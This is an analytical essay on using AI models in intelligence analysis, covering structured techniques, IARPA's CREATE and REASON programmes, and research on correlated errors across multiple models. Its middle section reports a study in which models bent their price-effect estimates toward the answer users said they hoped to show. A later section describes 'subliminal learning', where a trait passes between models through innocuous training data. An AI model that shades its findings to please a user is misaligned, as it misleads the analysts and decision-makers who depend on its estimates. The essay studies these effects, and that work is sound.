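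*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models do the whole analysis. Its benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases made from real documents, such as accident reports and scientific papers, with the conclusions removed. A model reads the facts and proposes hypotheses, each with supporting evidence or a plan for testing it. Fifteen models did this twice, once directly and once with the option of using any of 12 techniques adapted from intelligence analysis. In the ACH technique, the model scores each piece of evidence against each hypothesis in a matrix, then ranks the hypotheses by their inconsistency with the evidence. In another, devil's advocacy, it builds the strongest case against the leading hypothesis. A separate model then compared the answers in pairs, without being told where each came from, and the researchers converted the results into ratings.

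The techniques helped some models and hurt others. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points, and the share of comparisons it won rose from 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost 58 points, and its share fell from 72% to 57%. A model's performance without the techniques hardly predicted whether they would help it.

The detailed ratings are more encouraging for intelligence work. In the scientific cases, which ask for a single hypothesis, only three of the 15 models had a higher average rating with the techniques. In the cases about company finances, computer failures and accidents, which allow several hypotheses, 11 did. An intelligence problem is more like an accident investigation than a research proposal, so the techniques may be worth using in intelligence work. But the models could pick from all 12 techniques, and the results don't separate the effect of ACH from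 the effects of the others.

Zhong and colleagues also examined records of the models' intermediate work and found a fault they call candidate compression. Some models came up with several plausible explanations but submitted only a few. The structured techniques had worked, but the models dropped the alternatives in the last step, much as a tracker with a hundred hypotheses may send only one over the network.

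The ratings measure how well argued a set of hypotheses looks, not whether it contains the truth. Human experts' overall rankings of the models agreed closely with the judging model's, although agreement was weaker in biomedicine. The judging model was also instructed to prefer a few well-grounded hypotheses to many loosely grounded ones. That is reasonable for most readers, but it could penalise a model that keeps an unlikely attack on its list because of one agent's report.

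### When the request suggests the answer

When a model is asked to fill in a matrix, the wording of the request may reveal what the customer hopes to hear. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, measured how much such cues affect data analysis. They simulated price records for 50 hospitals, some of which merged, so they knew the true effect. By the end of the period, the mergers had raised prices by about 4.2% on average. Fourteen models analysed the data under three requests. One asked them to determine the effect, one said "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", and one said the user wanted to show that they didn't. With repeated runs and a second version of the data about shops, the models produced 2,160 answers.

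For each hospital department, they compared the average estimate under the neutral request, $\mu_N$, with the average under the request to show no increase, $\mu_P$:

$$\text{compliance} = \frac{\mu_N - \mu_P}{\mu_N}.$$

A model that estimates a 2% increase when asked neutrally and 0.5% under pressure scores 0.75, and one whose estimate doesn't change scores 0. The models that were more accurate under the neutral request often changed their estimates most under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut theirs sharply. Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable model can analyse the data in more ways that are defensible and is better at inferring what the user wants.

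One could object that "I want to show" is an instruction to argue a case, and that the models were following it. Allen and Peterson answer that an assistant can adapt the presentation to the user without changing the estimate. That seems right when someone will treat the output as a finding. Still, the wording is blunter than most real pressure, fourteen models are a small sample for a general link between accuracy and compliance, and newer models may behave differently.

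A small change in one rating can alter the result of a matrix. If a headquarters asks a model to "confirm that this is the annual exercise", and the model then rates the blood supplies as −1 for an exercise instead of −2, all three hypotheses tie. The commander would see only a reasonable-looking number in one of fifteen cells. Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question in confirming, disconfirming and neutral forms. For ACH, that means producing three matrices from the same evidence and checking any cell that differs between them.

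### One opinion in table form

Even a model that is not swayed by pressure has biases. Suppose it assumes that this neighbour never goes to war in winter. It may leave the attack off the list of hypotheses or, if the attack is listed, mark it down in row after row. The judgments in the finished matrix then all depend on that one assumption, even though they look independent.

More rows make this worse. Suppose a matrix has 20 items of evidence, each rating for the attack is typically off by one point, and, for simplicity, positive ratings count too. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 points. If they all come from the same assumption and point the same way, the total is off by 20, and adding evidence makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

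The matrix also can't reveal a hypothesis that nobody entered. The neighbour may be moving troops to defend the border because it fears an attack. That would explain the blood supplies equally well, but without a column for it, the blood report counts only as evidence that the neighbour will attack. Asking the same model to check its own list may help, but it could miss the explanation again for the same reason. The "Other" column in Stech and Elsässer's software at least reminds readers that the list may be incomplete.

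Separating the analyst's work from the model's may give better protection. Analysts can write their hypotheses before they see the model's, as the analyst in GroundWork's comparison did. They can also rate the most diagnostic rows before the model's ratings appear, because overruling a number on the screen is harder than writing one down. If the analyst rates the blood supplies 0 under the exercise hypothesis and the model rates them −2, someone can check whether the hospital sends blood to the exercise every year. None of the studies above tested this arrangement, so its value is a guess.

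A different model could do the scoring instead, but different models often produce similar judgments, so its agreement might be weak evidence. It would also start from the same vehicle count. If the forest holds 120 vehicles instead of 40, the first row of the border matrix could be the most diagnostic in the table, and rescoring would not reveal that.

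## IARPA programs on machine support for analytic reasoning

An analyst's unnoticed assumption is easier to catch if someone else works through the reasoning before the report goes out. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has run two programmes based on this idea. In CREATE, groups of people worked on each other's reasoning online. The goal of REASON was to build software that comments on an analyst's draft.

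IARPA pays outside teams, many from universities and companies, to work on a common problem. Jason Matheny, then its director, told Defense Daily that teams compete in tournaments with shared technical goals, where possible on unclassified stand-ins for intelligence problems. Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017) reports that he also said the agency spent most of its time on independent evaluations, such as checking how often forecasts came true.

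IARPA's ACE programme, launched in 2011, collected millions of forecasts of world events over four years, and a team named Good Judgment clearly won. IARPA's *Our Programs* lists CREATE among the programmes that ACE led to. Scoring by outcome suits forecasting well, because a forecast that two countries will sign a treaty by June turns out right or wrong. But a report on why an army has gathered at a border can be right even if it is badly argued, so CREATE needed a way to score the reasoning.

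### Four ways to argue in a group

In February 2017 IARPA announced contracts under its CREATE program (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) for teams led by the University of Melbourne, Monash University, Syracuse University and George Mason University. In *IARPA Program Seeks to Build Up Analytic Reasoning Through Crowdsourcing-Based Platforms*, Edwards (2017) names the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as the tester, working with Good Judgment.

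Melbourne's platform, SWARM, let members of a group write rival draft reports on the same question. Members commented on and rated each other's drafts, and the highest-rated draft became the basis of the group's report. Tim van Gelder, one of the project's leaders, told GCN (2017) that the main aim was "not rational consensus" and that the approach "requires ongoing disagreement". A complete rival report is much harder to ignore than a sentence about alternatives in someone else's report. But in the border case, if the draft that interpreted the evidence as signs of an exercise won, the draft that interpreted it as signs of an attack would remain on the platform, and its argument would be missing from the final report unless the group added it.

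A group can get alternatives to the customer if it sets out to do so. In April 2020, after CREATE had ended, about 100 researchers from eight Australian universities used SWARM for three weeks to analyse how to relax COVID-19 restrictions. IARPA describes their report, *Roadmap to Recovery*, as an analysis of alternative policies. The report gave the government two strategies, eliminating the virus or keeping it at a manageable level, and left the choice open.

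Monash's system, BARD, asked its users for a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows show what influences what and tables give the probabilities. For the border case, one node would be the purpose of the force, with exercise, bluff and attack as its possible values. An arrow would lead from there to "blood supplies sent forward", and another from the supplies to "agent reports blood supplies". If an allied service merely repeats the agent, its report depends on the agent's report and on nothing else:

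$$P(\text{allied report}\mid \text{agent's report},\ \text{supplies}) = P(\text{allied report}\mid \text{agent's report}).$$

Once users have entered the agent's report, adding the allied copy doesn't change the probability of an attack. The network therefore avoids double counting, but only if somebody knows about the copying and draws an arrow to represent it. All three explanations also still have a probability at the end.

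BARD's users first worked alone, then saw what the others had done and revised their own work, a procedure called the Delphi method. A facilitator then combined their work into one network and one report for the group. BARD could lose an alternative explanation at this step. For example, one member might know that the military hospital runs its own drill every autumn and add a node for it. If the facilitator leaves that node out, readers won't be able to tell from the final probabilities that anyone had an innocent explanation for the blood.

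Syracuse's platform, TRACE, combined structured techniques with a shared workspace where people could build on work others had left. Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018) report that a light structure seemed to work better than a rigid one. That fits the ACH trial in which few trained analysts followed the procedure exactly. But a light structure may not make anyone write down a second hypothesis.

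George Mason's system, *Co-Arg* (2018), added judgments from a crowd to an existing tool called Cogent. The analyst has to think of the possible answers. According to *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (2019), Cogent then lays out how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion, how credible that evidence is, and where an assumption fills a gap. Users can change an assumption to see how the conclusion changes. The software also warns of some biases, including satisficing (accepting the first hypothesis that seems good enough). Such a warning could prompt an analyst who has considered only "exercise" to look further, but they would still have to think of "attack" themselves.

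### What the CREATE trials measured

Van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, in *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques*, compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on SWARM with reports produced by their organisations' usual methods. They measured the difference with Glass's delta, which divides the gap between the two average scores by the spread of scores in the control group:

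$$\Delta = \frac{\bar x_{\text{platform}}-\bar x_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}}.$$

The result was 1.37. If scores follow a bell curve, the average SWARM report was better reasoned than about 91% of the ordinary ones.

The Monash team published a randomised trial of BARD in 2020 with 256 participants. Twenty-five teams of six to nine people used BARD, and 58 people worked alone with ordinary office software. All of them worked on three probability problems over five weeks. The BARD teams did better on each problem, with effect sizes (delta) between 1.4 and 2.2. These effects are very large, but the Monash team wrote the problems, which suited a tool for calculating probabilities.

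The BARD trial doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of having several people on a problem. The same doubt applies to SWARM wherever its groups were larger than the teams that normally write a report. Choosing the best of several drafts can produce a large gain by itself. If eight people each write a draft and quality follows a bell curve, the best draft is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. A group that could reliably recognise its best draft would match SWARM's result without revising it. The agency would still get a better report, but in that case the gain would come from writing seven rival reports and discarding them.

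It is also unclear how much accuracy improves when reasoning does. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* examines Directive 203 and identifies three assumptions behind it: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture what good reasoning is, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. Two controlled experiments in the paper found limits on how reliably people could apply the criteria. BARD's trial tested accuracy, but on puzzles with correct answers. SWARM's main result concerns how well analysts argued, and a group can argue well from incorrect evidence, such as a wrong vehicle count.

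The University of Melbourne's *Making big sense of big data* described CREATE as a four-and-a-half-year project, but it ended in February 2020, about three years after the contracts were announced. IARPA reports more than 20 transfers to users from Sirius, an earlier programme that trained people to resist cognitive bias. It publicly describes only one use of CREATE, the Australian COVID-19 report.

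### Comments on a draft

Steven Rieber, who managed CREATE, later ran REASON, short for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online. He had spent years teaching structured techniques to analysts, who told him they rarely had time to use them. REASON was meant to require almost no extra work. In the example he gave in DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips to improve intel*, an analyst finishes a draft and presses a button. The software shows the analyst an overlooked report that contradicts the draft, and the analyst lowers the confidence of the judgment.

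In the border case, the overlooked report could be the agent's account of blood supplies. The software also looks for weak reasoning, which the call for proposals defines as reasoning that doesn't support the judgment or contains logical flaws (Intelligence Community News' *Army, IARPA release REASON BAA*). A good comment might point out that a draft took the government's announcement as proof of an exercise. In answers to prospective bidders in 2023, IARPA said the software had to distinguish a well-reasoned report from one that was merely well written or persuasive.

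IARPA's *REASON* program is meant to help analysts work out "which alternative explanations have the strongest support". The software would have to present that comparison through comments, some of which might come from running a structured technique automatically. For instance, it could fill in an Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) matrix in the background and mention only the row that counts against the draft. This is convenient, but the analyst would see one objection instead of the whole comparison.

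Rieber gave two reasons for not having the software write the report. The first was that the technology couldn't match experts who had followed a topic for years. That reason is weaker now that the CIA has used AI to generate an intelligence report. His second reason still holds. A fully automated report would have to be almost perfect, whereas an analyst can discard a bad comment from the software. The design also helps keep alternatives open, because the analyst commits to a view before seeing the machine's, so any disagreement between them is at least visible.

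IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cites the Curveball case as the kind of failure the programme should help to avoid. REASON might have helped a little, but the CIA analysts who explained away the satellite images could have dismissed a software comment about the images just as easily. Software also cannot find a spoken warning that nobody writes down.

### How IARPA planned to score REASON

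IARPA's *Methods for Evaluating Analytic Quality of Reasoning RFI* (2021) asked for ways to measure whether a report deals with all the key evidence, including contrary evidence. Some prospective bidders for REASON later complained that they couldn't design a system properly without knowing how testers would score its explanations and comments. IARPA refused to delay the deadline and promised to provide the scoring details once the programme had started.

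It did settle the outline. Each round of tests would have about 25 problems, drawing on a collection that included at least 25 years of output from 20 or more major news outlets. There were three tasks: find missing evidence, identify strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning, and turn the findings into useful comments. For the first, the software returns up to eight items in order of importance. IARPA named a measure from search-engine research, which in a common form is

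$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{r_i\,(1-\alpha)^{n_i}}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the relevance of the item in position $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of items above it from the same category. The penalty $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and $I$ is the sum for the best possible list. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and every item has a relevance of 1. A list of three reports about vehicle movements adds up to 1.44. A list with one vehicle report, the blood supplies and the intercepted call adds up to 2.13. If the mixed list is the best possible, it scores 1 and the repetitive one scores 0.68.

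This rewards software for looking in different directions, which should help surface evidence for other hypotheses. But evidence from different categories may not be independent. A newspaper article and an intercepted conversation could fall into different categories and both count in full, even if they repeat the same government announcement.

The scoring also doesn't penalize software for missing evidence that nobody found. Testers build the ideal list by searching the collection by hand and adding good items found by any team's software, so evidence that all of them miss never enters the list. One bidder asked whether the software could name evidence that wasn't in the collection but would strengthen or weaken the report if found. IARPA replied that answers to the test problems could cite only documents in the collection. In the border case, a suggestion to look for bridging equipment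 would therefore earn no points in the evidence test, although Directive 203 calls for analysts to provide this kind of indicator.

Each of the two phases was to end with an exam in which people working alone wrote reports with the software's help. Raters would score the reports on six of the directive's nine standards: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy. This scoring is the most direct incentive in either programme to keep rival explanations in the finished text. Its value depends on whether raters can apply the standards consistently, which the experiments in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* called into question.

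### Results by late 2026

IARPA's public description of REASON includes no test results and lists no agency that uses the software. IARPA didn't mention the program in its news items between June 2024 and January 2026. The two phases were to last 24 and 18 months, so if work began in late 2023, the second phase would run into 2027.

The lack of published results is only weak evidence that REASON failed. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Success and Failure*, most of IARPA's unclassified programmes become classified when they move to an intelligence agency, so their successes often go unpublicised. IARPA also planned to test REASON on classified documents and give the developers only unclassified summaries of the results. Still, there is no public evidence that REASON's comments improve reports, or that analysts act on the comments that contradict them.

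### When two analysts use the same tool

Even a successful exam would not show how well analysts who use the same software can check one another. Suppose two analysts work separately and each misses the blood report 30% of the time, so both miss it 9% of the time. They then get a tool that finds the report in 80% of cases. Because it searches the same files in the same way for both analysts, it alerts either both of them or neither. If they always heed the alert, each misses the report 6% of the time, and both miss it 1.8% of the time.

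The tool has made both analysts better, but it has also made their errors correlated. If one analyst has missed the report, there is a 30% chance that the other has too, five times what it would be if their errors were independent. A commander who treats their agreement as two independent opinions will be too confident. A misleading comment could do more harm, because it could lead both analysts to abandon a correct judgment for the same reason.

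Buying a second tool from another team might not keep analysts from making the same mistakes. IARPA barred the systems from calling outside services such as GPT-4 during tests, but it let teams build on open language models such as LLaMA, so two teams' tools could contain the same model. An average report score wouldn't reveal shared mistakes. To detect them, testers would have to give several people the same question and compare how often they make the same mistake with and without the software. The measures IARPA outlined in 2023 don't include that comparison.

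## Running different AI models on the same question

If two analysts who share a tool tend to make the same mistakes, a headquarters could give them different tools. The usual proposal is to put the same question to models from different makers and treat disagreement as a warning. In *Benefits and Risks of CIA Moving to AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis*, Keenan, a retired analyst who served at NATO and the Pentagon, recommends "cross-model validation" along with adversarial testing. Microsoft's Model Council mode already sends one question to research agents built on GPT and Claude, keeps both full reports, and summarizes where they agree and diverge.

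In the border case, one model might conclude that the force is there for an exercise and another that it will attack. The commander then knows that at least one of them is wrong. If both conclude that it is there for an exercise, the value of their agreement depends on how often they make the same mistake.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

Software engineers tried a version of this with N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Separate programmers write several programs from one specification, and a vote settles any difference between the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) lists systems that used two programs and treated disagreement as an alarm. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control disconnected if its two programs differed by more than a set amount. A Swedish railway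 system turned its signals red. Both systems had a safe state to fall back on, but a commander deciding whether to move troops usually doesn't.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that read radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

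The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, we would expect two or more to fail together in about 126 cases. There were actually 1,255 such cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so moving the work to another institution would not have removed them. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to reduce such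 failures.

The experiment used small programs, mostly written by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers answered that they had examined one hypothesis, statistical independence. Several versions may still be more reliable than one, but less reliable than independence predicts. Cost was also an obstacle to N-version programming, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap.

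### How often models share a mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors in language models, covering more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

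Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. An agency that buys the best model from each of three companies may therefore get three models whose remaining mistakes are unusually alike.

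The pattern also appears in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of the questions.

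Models can appear to share an error when the test itself is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models apparently got wrong, but in some cases the models agreed because the question or its official answer was faulty. Counting such cases overstates how often models make the same mistakes.

Forecasting is closer to intelligence work. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). The average error correlation between models was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models overestimated the chance of an event, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

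Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise". That may be too strong, because part of the correlation comes from events nobody could predict. If two forecasters each give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors will always be identical, and so perfectly correlated, although neither has made a mistake. Spiro's comparison figure for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from other work and may not involve equally unpredictable questions. The models are also old now. The 0.77 correlation is still a useful warning for anyone who plans to average several models' forecasts, because averaging can't remove errors they share, whatever the cause.

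### What three models are worth

The formula that discounts related reports, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, also gives the effective number of models, which is how many independent models would give an equally precise average. It assumes the models are about equally accurate, every pair is about equally correlated, and the user takes a plain average. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, the effective number is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Adding more such models can't raise it above 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

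Other tasks give somewhat higher numbers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost always. In *RoPoLL* (2026), correlations among 13 judging models capped the effective number of judges at about 2.0 on two datasets and 1.4 on a third.

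An effective number doesn't directly give the value of two matching yes-or-no answers. For that, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity. If two models are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, both are wrong with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The table applies this to the simplified border question, where the chance of an attack is 50% and each model is right 80% of the time.

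| Error correlation | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right | Share of one model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 94% | 80% |
| 0.36 | 10% | 88% | 51% |
| 0.77 | 16% | 82% | 18% |

When two models have a correlation of 0.77, agreement from the second raises confidence in the answer by two percentage points, and the second model misses more than 80% of the first model's errors.

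### Why pairs can't reveal co-failure

With three or more models, even perfect knowledge of every pair leaves out something important. Suppose three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Each is wrong on 20, and each pair is wrong together on 10, so every pair has an error correlation of 0.375. The shared errors can fall in two quite different ways:

| | All pairs fail on the same 10 questions | Each pair fails on its own 10 questions |
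|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Majority wrong | 10 | 30 |
| All three agree | 70 | 70 |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 60 of 70 | 70 of 70 |

In the first case the co-failure rate is 10%, and the models give a commander the same wrong answer on those questions. In the second case the rate is zero, so any error produces a visible disagreement. The models disagree on 30 questions in both cases, so the commander can't tell the cases apart by counting disagreements.

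Disagreement gives better warning of errors when each pair of models fails on its own questions, but voting works worse. The majority is then wrong 30% of the time, more often than any single model. A headquarters would catch all of those errors if it looked into every disagreement, but would make them if it adopted the majority answer. The usefulness of running several models therefore depends partly on whether anyone sees the dissenting answer.

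Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often models all fail on the same question. On 330 mathematics problems that required a written answer, all 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

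Chen's explanation is that some questions defeat every model. If a share $\pi$ of questions does so, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability $\alpha$, the co-failure rate for $m$ models is

$$\beta(m)=\pi+(1-\pi)\,\alpha^{m}.$$

With $\pi = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, a single model is wrong 24% of the time, three models are all wrong 5.8% of the time, and ten are all wrong 5.0% of the time. Adding more models never brings the rate below 5%. In the border case, the models might all be wrong because the neighbour made an unpublished change to its mobilisation plans. Every model would have learned the old plans from public writing and would interpret the depot traffic based on them.

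The form of the question matters too. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with multiple-choice options and then without. Without options, all the models failed on the same ten questions. With options, there were essentially no such shared failures, because when dozens of models choose from a short list, at least one is likely to pick the right answer, if only by luck. Intelligence questions rarely come with a list of options, so multiple-choice tests probably make a set of models look safer than it is.

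Chen counts a co-failure even if the models give different wrong answers. A commander comparing those answers would see the disagreement and be warned, so all 67 models would have agreed on a wrong answer to at most 5.2% of those problems. A shared wrong answer is more dangerous, and Kim and colleagues found that it is common when two models both err.

### When models list the hypotheses

Different models may propose similar hypotheses as well as judge them similarly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different makers often gave very similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases.

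Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that work in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The original study had compared the similarity of answers to one request with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests. This is a weak test, since any two answers to the same question share a subject. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some excess similarity remained, that prompting could reliably make answers more varied, and that the original's best-known example did not hold up. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

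A test more like intelligence analysis used psychotherapy cases, which allow several defensible readings. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) had 16 models from ten families interpret 15 invented cases. They computed an effective number of distinct readings, which would be 1 if all the texts had the same meaning and 16 if they had nothing in common. The average was 1.69, compared with 1.43 when one model answered repeatedly.

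The figure probably understates the real differences. The models wrote to a fixed template and chose from the same ten schools of therapy, so their texts were bound to be similar. Two reports on the border force could also match in nearly every sentence but differ on whether an attack is likely, and a measure of overall similarity would give that difference little weight.

Models differ on some security questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), their choices diverged most on escalation and least on proliferation, and the most forceful model varied by area. *The Prompt War* (2025) asked older models whether to intervene militarily. For most of them, the main reasons to intervene were high public support at home and a good chance of victory, but the models weighted the costs differently. Both studies show which actions models would choose, but may not show whether models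 would interpret an adversary's intentions differently.

It makes sense to keep every distinct hypothesis the models suggest instead of taking a vote. If four models propose exercise, bluff and attack, and a fifth adds that the neighbour may be moving troops because it fears an attack itself, the fifth supplies the column missing from the earlier matrix. The Colombian law results support this approach, since at least one model was right far more often than the majority was. However, a longer list takes analysts longer to review, and getting similar lists from five models doesn't show that the list is complete.

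### Which differences help

Rewording the prompt is the easiest way to vary the judges, but there is little evidence that it makes them more independent. Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent votes with each of three prompts. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions, combined models and prompts into 21 judges and found them worth about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a new prompt helped little compared with adding a new family of models. The whole panel still outperformed every single judge, so even 2.6 votes can be useful. Rewording is also useful for detecting a model that follows the customer's wishes, as in Allen and Peterson's tests, though this is a separate problem from lack of independence.

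Sampling the same model several times is not a substitute for using different models. In Chen's tests, repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy. Resampling shows how much a model's answers vary, but the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model, could create a specialist in one country's army. But the specialist would share its base with the original model, and Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture share more errors. Training a model on another model's output can also pass on unwanted traits, an effect Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes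 showed a preference for cats too. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models.

If a headquarters trained its second model on material the first one wrote, a bias could pass between them without appearing in any sentence a reviewer could delete. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights.

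Changing the maker usually lowers error correlation, by amounts that vary a good deal:

| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The last row comes from reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate unknown quantities and found no detectable effect of model family. Its error correlations were about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases.

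A lower correlation also reduces joint errors less than one might expect. In the data behind the last row, pairs from one family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another way of reading the models' activity, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The formula for joint errors explains why. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, reducing their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint error from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 17% lowers it to 8.0%. A slightly better second model can therefore reduce joint errors as much as a more different one.

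Architecture and training data are harder to assess, because makers change them together and disclose little about the data. Spiro suggests that overlapping training data, similar architecture and similar training from human feedback may each contribute to the shared forecasting errors, but the study can't separate their effects.

An agency could choose models by how differently they write, rather than by labels such as maker and architecture. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed pairs of answers from 38 models using a standard compression program. Two texts with similar structure compress to a smaller size together than two unrelated ones. After correcting for length and the mix of characters, they chose sets of five models whose answers compressed poorly together. Under majority vote, these sets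 gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable sets chosen at random. Differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared errors once the analysis accounted for structure, so two reports that say different things may still come from models with the same weaknesses.

Methods that don't process language should make errors least like those of a language model. A Bayesian network of the kind BARD's users built, or a rule that raises an alarm whenever blood supplies and ammunition both move forward, will not misread a phrase the way a language model might. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends rule-based checks and human review for this reason. The argument is plausible, but none of these studies measured how far such methods' errors correlate with those of language models. People who write the rules can also share a model's assumptions. In Spiro's data,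 human forecasts made before ChatGPT appeared were too high or too low on much the same topics as the models' forecasts, although with only five topics the resemblance could be chance.

### Where disagreement earns its keep

Using different models helps most when they are about equally good and fail on different questions. Chen found that three answers from a mix of similarly good models were on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than three from the best model alone. When the models were of unequal quality, a majority vote of three was on average 10 points less accurate on hard questions than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

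Some strong models make distinctive mistakes. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common sense. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, and its mistakes overlapped least with those of the other models, possibly in part because it made fewer of them.

A second model can be especially helpful when the first gives a wrong answer with high confidence. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model read another's answer and measured how improbable each word was according to the reading model. On a broad knowledge test, this measure scored 0.73 at identifying wrong answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. The models were small, and current ones may behave differently, but the method takes little compute and can flag errors that the first model's own uncertainty misses.

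Agreement deserves less trust. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that a model's agreement with itself across repeated answers only weakly predicted correctness, and was the worst predictor for the most consistent leading model. Gradient Institute advises treating unanimity on an ambiguous question as a possible warning sign. If the evidence at the border fits both an exercise and an attack, but five models all confidently answer "exercise", an analyst should ask what the models have in common.

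Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors before anyone knows the truth. An analyst asks two models to judge a claim and its opposite, such as "the force will attack this month" and "the force will not attack this month". If both models accept both statements, they are certainly wrong about the same one. Across tests, this exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It can't expose the rest, where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

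The models need to answer separately, since models that read one another's answers may converge. Running several models also helps only with errors that the models introduce, not with errors in the input they all receive, such as a wrong vehicle count.

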